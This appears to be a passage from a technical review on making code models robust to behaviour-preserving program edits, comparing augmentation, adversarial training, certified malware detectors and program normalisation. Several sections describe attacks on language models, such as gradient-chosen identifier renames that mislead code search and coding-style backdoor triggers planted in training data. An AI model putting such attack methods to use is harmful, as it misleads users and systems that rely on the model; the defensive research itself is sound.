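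Liu and colleagues then varied the share of altered requests from 0% to 100% and found the best balance between robustness and scores on unaltered requests at 50% to 70%. Across the whole range, scores on unaltered requests fell by less than five points, while relative degradation fell by up to 20 points. The trend was not steady, and some models became less robust when the share rose.

Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of data, with 60% of the requests altered. Doubling it reduced relative degradation by an average of 25% to 35% in four of the six set-ups. Tripling it brought little further benefit and sometimes made the results worse, though CodeGen-2B continued to improve. The researchers generally made a fixed number of passes through the data, so larger datasets probably also meant more training steps, and part of the benefit may have come from longer training.

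### Teaching a model to write equivalent programs

Instead of showing a model altered programs, developers can train it to produce them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, did this with QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Each rewritten program earned

reward = 1.3·(1 if it compiles, otherwise 0) + 0.5·(1 if its outputs match the original's on the tests, otherwise 0)

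A model could get the full reward by copying the original program, so Li and colleagues rejected exact copies but allowed small changes such as new variable names. Half of the training steps went to rewriting programs and the other half to carrying out editing requests. When the trained model receives a request, it first writes an equivalent version of the program and then edits that version.

This training gives the full reward for any equivalent program, whether or not that program would mislead a model, so it does not search for harmful edits. It could still improve robustness, because a model that can rewrite unusual code in a familiar form may edit that code more easily.

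Li and colleagues tested this on EditBench, a set of editing requests from real software projects. They applied a fixed mixture of changes to docstrings, code and layout. For comparison, they trained another copy of QwQ-32B for the same number of steps on editing alone. The last column gives the share of tasks with the same result, pass or fail, before and after the changes:

| Model | Unaltered tasks passed | Altered tasks passed | Same result |
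|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B trained on editing alone | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |

SemRep had the most consistent results. It led the model trained on editing alone by 13.9 percentage points. The 6.7% improvement in the paper's abstract matches the comparison with o4-mini instead.

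The pass rates are less favourable to SemRep, which lost 3.7 points on the altered tasks, the same as o4-mini and the untrained QwQ-32B. The model trained on editing alone lost 2.8. SemRep therefore scores higher on altered tasks because it edits better in general, not because its score drops less.

Consistency is also hard to interpret without knowing how often results change by chance. The percentages correspond to 108 tasks, of which 12 changed result for SemRep and 27 for the model trained on editing alone. The models' output is partly random, so some results would change even if the same unaltered task were run twice, but the comparison doesn't include a repeat run to measure this. It also doesn't separate the effects of changing docstrings from those of changing code.

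### Producing and checking transformed programs

Training on altered code requires transformations that preserve the code's behaviour. Writing them by hand takes time, so *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to design and write them. It then uses these transformations to attack and train clone detectors, which decide whether two programs do the same thing.

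The process has three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro sees five Python programs and proposes a transformation that would work on all of them and differs from those already on its list. It then writes 20 versions of a tool that carries out the transformation. Hooda and colleagues ran each version on 1,000 programs that came with tests, and gave it this score:

score = average over programs of (1 if the transformed program passes its tests, otherwise 0) × (distance from the original)

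The distance is the clone detector's estimate, which ranges from 0 when it is certain that two programs are clones to 1 when it is certain that they are not. So the best version is the one that misleads the detector most without breaking too many programs. The finished tool is ordinary software, so it can transform any number of programs without further calls to the language model.

Finally, a search combines the transformations. It applies each one separately to the original program and discards any result that isn't valid Python or fails a test. It keeps the five results furthest from the original according to the detector, applies every transformation to each of those, and repeats the process. With 20 transformations and ten rounds, the search produces up to 920 candidates for each program.

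The tests removed many failures. Each of the 20 new transformations produced a changed, working program for between 11 and 840 of the 1,000 programs. Some of the low figures are for transformations that rarely apply, but renaming applies to nearly all programs. The language model's renaming tool worked on 760 programs, compared with 989 for an older, hand-written tool, so it probably broke or left unchanged many programs that the older tool handled correctly.

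The programs came from coding competitions, where good tests are standard. Much ordinary code has few tests or none, so the same filter would miss more faulty transformations there.

Hooda and colleagues also measured how much variety a set of transformations offers. They define its diameter as the largest distance, according to the detector, between any two versions of a program that k transformations can produce. Its diversity is

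diversity = (diameter of the full set) / (average diameter after removing one transformation)

A value near 1 means the set would lose little if any one member were removed. Extra versions of four familiar edits, such as renaming variables and converting loops, soon stopped adding variety, while the 20 new transformations kept adding it. Against CodeBERT, the search reached an average distance of 0.243 with hand-written versions of the familiar edits, 0.533 with 20 machine-written versions of them, and 0.947 with the new transformations.

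Hooda and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on programs that each had a 50% chance of being changed by one of the four familiar edits, chosen at random. Training on machine-written versions of these edits made the model more robust to them, including the hand-written versions, but helped only slightly against the 20 new transformations. CodeBERT is small, but testing larger models only on the edits used in training can also miss this weakness.

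### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses altered programs that don't depend on the model's final weights, while an adaptive test searches for new altered programs after training ends. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on the same models and got very different results.

The task was code search, in which a model turns a written query and each program into embeddings and ranks the programs by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The attacker renames identifiers in an irrelevant program to make it look more similar to the query, using the gradient to pick names and favoring words close to those in the query.

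Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+, a model with 110 million parameters, to give these altered programs low similarity and the correct ones high similarity. One version trained only on such examples, and another also trained on ordinary search data. They measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The last two columns show how much an attack raised similarity, in hundredths:

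| Training | Search quality | Attack made on the original model | Attack made on the model being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 72.4 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Attacked programs only | 34.1 | −22.7 | 7.1 |
| Attacked programs and ordinary data | 72.3 | 4.0 | 34.7 |

In the static test, mixed training appeared to remove 90% of the attack's effect without harming search. In the adaptive test, the reduction was only 13%. The model had learned to resist the names that misled its old weights, but its new weights had different weaknesses. Attacks made on the newly trained model also worked on three other search models, so the remaining weakness was not unique to it.

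The version trained only on attacked programs withstood the adaptive attack much better, but its search quality fell by more than half. Robustness alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gave every program the same similarity score would resist every attack but be useless for search.

This experiment doesn't show that in-loop training would fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe training on attacked programs, but they don't describe replacing those programs as the weights changed, as in-loop training does. On code2vec, in-loop training was far more effective than one pass over perturbed programs.

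An adaptive test should attack the whole system, including any filter or majority vote in the defence, as in EnBecome. The search should be at least as strong as any used in training, and testers should extend it until further steps stop finding worse edits. Wang and colleagues checked this for the original model and found that doubling the rounds from five to ten raised similarity by less than 0.02. Testers should also try kinds of edit that were left out of training, because tests without them would miss CodeBERT's failure against unfamiliar transformations.

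The evaluations of CodeFort, SemRep and fine-tuning on altered requests all used edits chosen without regard to the trained model's weaknesses. CodeFort's worst-of-ten score is stricter than a score from one random version, but ten random versions will usually miss a rare failure. These scores therefore measure how well the models handle random variation, not deliberate attacks.

### How vulnerable larger models remain

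Large code search models were also vulnerable to perturbed programs. Wang and colleagues used CodeT5+ to perturb a tenth of the irrelevant programs for each query, then tested other models on the perturbed programs. The search quality of Nomic-embed-code, which has 7 billion parameters, fell from 83.0 to 6.0. OASIS fell from 80.6 to 6.0, although its training had included irrelevant programs with misleadingly similar keywords.

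This test was severe because each query had its own set of about 50 attacked programs. When 20 queries shared a collection of 500 programs, with one attacked program aimed at each query, Nomic-embed-code's score fell by 14.4 points. The correct program usually dropped below first place but stayed in the top five.

General-purpose language models were less vulnerable but still affected. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro had to choose which of several candidate functions matched a written description. Wang and colleagues replaced two of the wrong candidates with programs attacked through CodeT5+. Accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points across five programming languages. On C++, it fell from 92% to 70% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 92% to 72% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

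These models were harder to mislead with implausible names. Their accuracy fell by only 2 to 6 points when the attack no longer had to preserve the original naming style, whereas the embedding models were as vulnerable as before. The attacks came from a much smaller model, so attacks tailored to GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-3.1-Pro might lower accuracy further. Neither this test nor the one in which refactoring lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success at finding vulnerabilities shows how much transformed code the models had seen in training, so we can't use the results to estimate how much such training would help.

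## Is augmentation the practical choice for code?

The case for training code models on perturbed programs rests on four premises:

1. Solving the inner maximisation exactly is too slow to repeat throughout training.
2. Guaranteed bounds are unavailable or too loose for realistic edits to programs.
3. An affordable search finds edits harmful enough to be worth training on.
4. Training on those edits also protects against edits the model hasn't seen.

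This is an argument by elimination, so it can fail even if all four premises are true, because it may overlook an option. It considers exact solutions, bounds and training on perturbed programs, but developers can also rewrite every program into a standard form before giving it to the model, which removes some edits altogether.

### What each method costs

The table measures work in ordinary training steps, each of which runs the model forwards and backwards once.

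| Method | Work per training example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1 step | Loss on the original program |
| Random augmentation | 1 step, or 2 if training keeps the original too | Average loss over random edits |
| In-loop gradient search with M rounds | M + 1 steps | Lower bound on the worst-case loss |
| Black-box search with Q model runs | About Q/3 + 1 steps | Lower bound on the worst-case loss |
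| IBP | About 2 steps | Upper bound on the worst-case loss |
| Integer programming | No fixed amount; at worst it doubles with every binary variable | Exact worst-case loss |

The digit classifier in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* was trained against 20 rounds of gradient search, so each example took about as much computation as 21 ordinary training steps. A black-box search with 4,096 model runs takes about as much as 1,366 steps. These counts exclude the time needed to rewrite and check the programs, which can be most of the total when edits change a program's structure.

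A rough estimate shows how much the speed of the search matters. Suppose a model trains on 150,000 programs for ten passes, with a new search for every program on every pass, for a total of 1.5 million inner problems. At one second each, solving them one after another would take about 17 days, not counting the training itself.

A hundred machines would cut this to about four hours, provided that each batch contains at least a hundred programs. Searches within a batch can run in parallel, but the next batch can't start until the weights are updated. Exact solvers are much less practical. At the solving times reported for two small MNIST networks, the same number of searches would take 61 days for one and six and a half years for the other.

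### Exact solutions during training

The budget is based on solving a separate problem for every program on every pass, but some classifiers don't need this. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) used a verifier inside the training loop to prove statements about all possible inputs, so a single proof covers the whole dataset.

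One of their classifiers detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. It adds up the scores of simple rules. For example, one rule lowers the total by 1.99 if a site has at most one background worker and doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers. The researchers required that adding workers never make a site look less suspicious.

In their example, the verifier finds two sites that break this requirement. They differ only in that one has one worker and the other has three, and the site with three gets the lower score. The training procedure turns this pair into a constraint on the rules' scores, trains for one pass while enforcing it, and calls the verifier again. It stops when the verifier finds no more violations. A classifier of Twitter spam accounts met five such requirements together, but its true-positive rate was 5.4% lower and its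 false-positive rate 0.1% higher.

This is a counterexample to the claim that exact methods are too slow for training. But it depends on the classifier being a collection of simple rules over features such as an account's number of followers. Neural networks that read source code are far too large for current verifiers, so the claim still holds for them.

### Guarantees for program edits

IBP takes less time per step than a gradient search with several rounds, but its loose bounds and the limited range of edits they cover are serious problems for code. Boxes drawn separately around each occurrence of a variable include many impossible programs, and inserting code shifts every box after it.

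Model size is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most formal verification methods work only on models much smaller than those used in practice.

The best recent argument for guarantees comes from malware detection. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out that the size of an edit hardly matters there, because nobody looks at a malicious program's contents before running it. An attacker can easily add material to a compiled program, but removing material is difficult without the source code.

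They therefore chose 40 features that such an attacker can't easily lower, such as the number of sections in the file. They fed these to a monotonic classifier, whose score for maliciousness never falls when a feature rises. If a program already scores above the detection threshold, adding material can't bring its score below it. The proof doesn't use intervals or random sampling, and it holds for any number of edits.

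They compared this with detectors that use EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Detection quality in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious program above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%. Robustness comes from eight attacks on 200 malicious programs:

| Detector | Features | Detection quality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
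| Boosted trees with adversarial training | EMBER | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen features | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen features | 76.2% | 100%, with a proof |

The guarantee comes with worse detection. With the same 40 features, ordinary boosted trees were 16 points better at detection and withstood 99% of the tests. Adversarial training kept all of the original detection quality, which supports the case for augmentation when a guarantee isn't essential. The proof also relies on limits to what the attacker can change, and someone with the malware's source code could get around them by lowering some of the features.

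Gimenez and colleagues also built ERDALT, a network that learns from example attacks how to combine fragile features into sturdier ones. For instance, an attacker might replace calls to one file-opening function with calls to an equivalent one. This changes the number of calls to each function but not the total, so the total is a sturdier feature. ERDALT reached 93.0% detection quality and 96.0% robustness. Its robustness is only empirical, because its guarantee would hold only if the training data included every effect that an attacker's edits can have on the features.

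Monotonic detectors don't extend easily to renaming. If changing `total` to `amount` raised a feature, changing it back would lower that feature. Because renaming is reversible, any feature that it never lowers must stay constant, so a monotonic model would have to ignore the names.

Randomised smoothing may also provide guarantees. *RS-Del* (2023) uses random deletion to certify sequence classifiers against a limited number of edits. Gimenez and colleagues object that smoothing significantly lowers the accuracy of malware detectors and covers only small changes. For code models, the proof of EnBecome's published certificate has gaps, and a corrected certificate would cover only a few names. Guarantees therefore exist for some classifiers and some edits, but not yet for a large transformer facing both renaming and structural changes.

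### Finding harmful edits at a reasonable cost

Searching for harmful names with gradients takes fairly little compute, but gradients help much less with structural edits. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with models that identify a program's author, in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*. The attack they defended against used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up sequences of edits and tries random continuations to see which look promising. It took minutes to produce one adversarial program.

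To make adversarial training feasible, they started from a trained model and searched only once per pass through the data. They also cut the maximum search depth from 25 to 5 and the number of random continuations at each point from 50 to 10. Training still took more than 20 days on a 72-core machine, although the dataset had only 1,632 files.

Rewriting the program can be slow even without a search. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a set of transformations to compiled programs, and 23 out of 620 exceeded a two-hour limit. Compiled programs are especially hard to rewrite because the software must work out their structure without the source code.

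Some searches are impractical for these reasons, but training can be useful without finding the worst possible edit. Uhm and colleagues made models mistake different pieces of code for similar ones in up to 100% of attempts while adding fewer than 15 instructions on average. When harmful edits are this common, a modest search will find many of them. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), using reinforcement learning to search over real program changes made a commercial antivirus model almost perfectly robust against the attackers it was designed to resist. The model's performance on unaltered programs didn't fall and sometimes improved.

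Developers can also avoid the discrete search by perturbing embeddings, as SPACE does. Han and colleagues found that SPACE added 37 minutes of training time for defect detection, compared with 39 hours for RoPGen, which rewrites actual programs. SPACE was somewhat less effective than RoPGen, but it reduced the success of every attack they tried. The perturbed embeddings may not correspond to any real program, but they were evidently close enough to help. The premise is therefore sound for names and many simple edits, but weaker for long sequences of structural changes.

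### Protection against edits the model hasn't seen

The evidence is weakest on whether training protects against new edits. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained model correctly identified about 60% of authors under the weakened attack used in training, but only 25.1% under the full-strength attack. In code search, training also helped far more against old attacks than against new ones.

Both models trained on perturbed programs that were out of date or came from a weak search, so neither result is a fair test of the method at its best. Training with a stronger search worked better in Srikant and colleagues' experiments, even against an attack that wasn't used in that training.

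Training helps less against kinds of edit it didn't cover. CodeBERT, for example, gained little against transformations left out of its training. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* treats this as expected, and recommends deciding which kinds of attack matter and training on examples of all of them. For code, this means that a model trained only on renaming should not be assumed robust to refactoring. The fourth premise is defensible only in a narrower form: training protects against new examples of the kinds of edit it covers, if the search used in training is about as strong as the attacker's.

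### Normalising programs before prediction

Program normalisation removes edits instead of teaching a model to tolerate them. In Wang and colleagues' version, called normalize-and-predict, software converts every training program to a standard form, and the model trains only on the converted programs. The software converts each new program in the same way before the model makes a prediction.

If the standard form uses `while` loops, a program with a `for` loop and an attacker's copy with a `while` loop become identical, so the model must give them the same answer. In the two-variable toy classifier, replacing both names with fixed placeholders would turn all nine cases into one.

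Two programs belong to the same group if a chain of permitted edits, each applied in either direction, connects them. If the normaliser always converts every program in a group to the same standard form, no sequence of permitted edits, however long, can change the model's prediction. This guarantee holds for any type of model, including random forests, which have no gradients to guide an attack. The standard form doesn't depend on the model's weights, so each training program needs to be converted only once.

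The guarantee covers consistency but not correctness, so a model that gives every program the same answer would satisfy it. Normalisation can also remove useful information, but Wang and colleagues prove that if every edit is reversible, the best possible accuracy under attack is the same as for the min-max objective. With reversible edits, an attacker could turn any program in a group into any other, so a model that is right under attack already has to give the whole group one answer.

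One-way edits can make normalisation worse than adversarial training. Suppose a rare program A can become either B or C, but neither can change back. B and C each make up 49% of programs and have different labels. Normalisation puts all three in one group, so it can classify only one of the two common programs correctly. Without normalisation, a model can get A wrong but both B and C right, for an accuracy of 98%.

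### FastNorm in practice

Finding an exact standard form may require listing every variant of a program, so Wang and colleagues used a shortcut called FastNorm, which applies simplifying rules until none can be applied. The rules turn `for` loops into `while` loops, split compound conditions, replace true and false with 1 and 0, and delete unused variables. Each rewrite lowers a count of features such as `for` loops, so the process must end. For example, a program that starts with a count of 12 needs at most 12 rewrites.

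They tested it on C++ solutions by 204 authors to eight programming problems. The attacker had 42 kinds of edit, of which FastNorm reverses 35. These are the results for an LSTM:

| Programs | No defence | Adversarial training | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Attacked with the 35 edits FastNorm reverses | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| Attacked with all 42 edits | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
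| Attacked with the other 7, starting from the standard form | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

Normalisation did better than adversarial training in every row, and converting the dataset took less than 12 hours instead of more than 20 days. But the adversarial training used a slow search that Wang and colleagues had to weaken, so the comparison doesn't show that normalisation would beat adversarial training with a good gradient-based search.

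FastNorm also doesn't fully achieve the theoretical guarantee. With a perfect normaliser, the 35 reversible edits would have no effect, but with FastNorm they lowered accuracy by five points. Two versions of a program can reach different final forms, depending on which rules apply.

The 71.5% figure is also too optimistic. An attacker with all 42 edits should do at least as much harm as one with seven of them, yet accuracy was much lower with seven. The larger search probably mostly tried edits that FastNorm then undid. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 49.9%, still about twice the adversarially trained model's lowest score.

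### Edits that normalisation can't undo

The seven remaining edits include moving a function's code into the place that calls it, and renaming functions and variables to imitate another author. Wang and colleagues did not change names because names are evidence of who wrote the program. Hiding names can also make a model less accurate at other tasks, as it did for code2vec, so developers have to decide whether names are useful enough to justify the risk of relying on them.

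No normaliser can handle every behaviour-preserving edit, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically. Even thorough normalisation leaves many stylistic differences in place. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) removed comments, docstrings and type annotations from Python programs written by language models, and replaced local names with numbered placeholders. The programs still passed their tests at the same rate. For most pairs of models, a trained classifier could still tell which model had written which program at a rate well above chance. An attacker could change the patterns that classifier relied on.

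Normalisers can also contain bugs. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's tool missed some names, and another broke import statements inside functions. A faulty normaliser affects every program the model reads, not only those an attacker has altered.

Attackers can also choose edits that the standard form doesn't address. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) studies attackers who plant programs in the training data so that a particular coding style triggers a wrong answer. Imposing a uniform style on the training programs had very limited success, and any protection depended on that style overlapping with the trigger.

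Code generators raise a further difficulty, because their output has to use the names in the prompt. If the normaliser replaces `total` with `v0`, the software must change `v0` back in the model's output. That is easy, but the written request may also mention `total`, and the model could then fail to connect it with `v0` in the code.

### When another method is better

For a large code model that faces renaming and varied structural edits, training on perturbed programs remains the most practical single method. Random augmentation is the sensible place to start because it adds little work. It produced most of CodeFort's gains, but in one function-naming test it produced less than a third of the gain from in-loop training. Other methods are better in several situations.

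Heuristic search is unnecessary when the attacker has only a few options. If a program has 20 permitted versions, for example, running the model on all of them takes about as much computation as seven ordinary training steps and finds the exact worst case. Training can then follow the min-max objective without approximation. For classifiers built from simple rules, a verifier can even prove a property for every input.

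Security applications may need a guarantee even if it lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that proofs about individual test programs are not enough, because malware changes over time and attackers can start from unusual programs. Monotonic detectors avoid this problem, since their guarantee holds for every program above the detection threshold. But any guarantee covers only the edits it is defined for, and *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

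Han and colleagues defend EnBecome by pointing out that users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it. EnBecome also saves time at first because it skips the training, but it makes every prediction slower. For defect detection, the added prediction time equals SPACE's 37 minutes of training after about 1,100 programs, and RoPGen's 39 hours after about 69,000.

Normalisation is the better choice whenever it removes an edit completely and the lost information doesn't matter. For example, much of the dead code that Zhang and colleagues used to test CodeFort sat under conditions such as `if False`, so ordinary software can detect and delete it. If a tool removed all of the dead code before the model read the prompt, the original model should score as well as it does on unaltered prompts, with no retraining. CodeFort's training recovered only about three quarters of the drop in the largest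 model's score.

The two methods can also work together. Wang and colleagues propose normalising the edits that software can reliably reverse, then using adversarial training for the rest:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in R(N(x)) of L(w, x′, y) ]

N(x) is the standard form of program x, and R(N(x)) contains that form and every program that the remaining edits can produce from it. The search has fewer edits to consider, so it should be faster and miss less. If the normalised edits are reversible and the normaliser is exact, the best achievable accuracy under attack doesn't fall. Wang and colleagues left testing the combination to future work.
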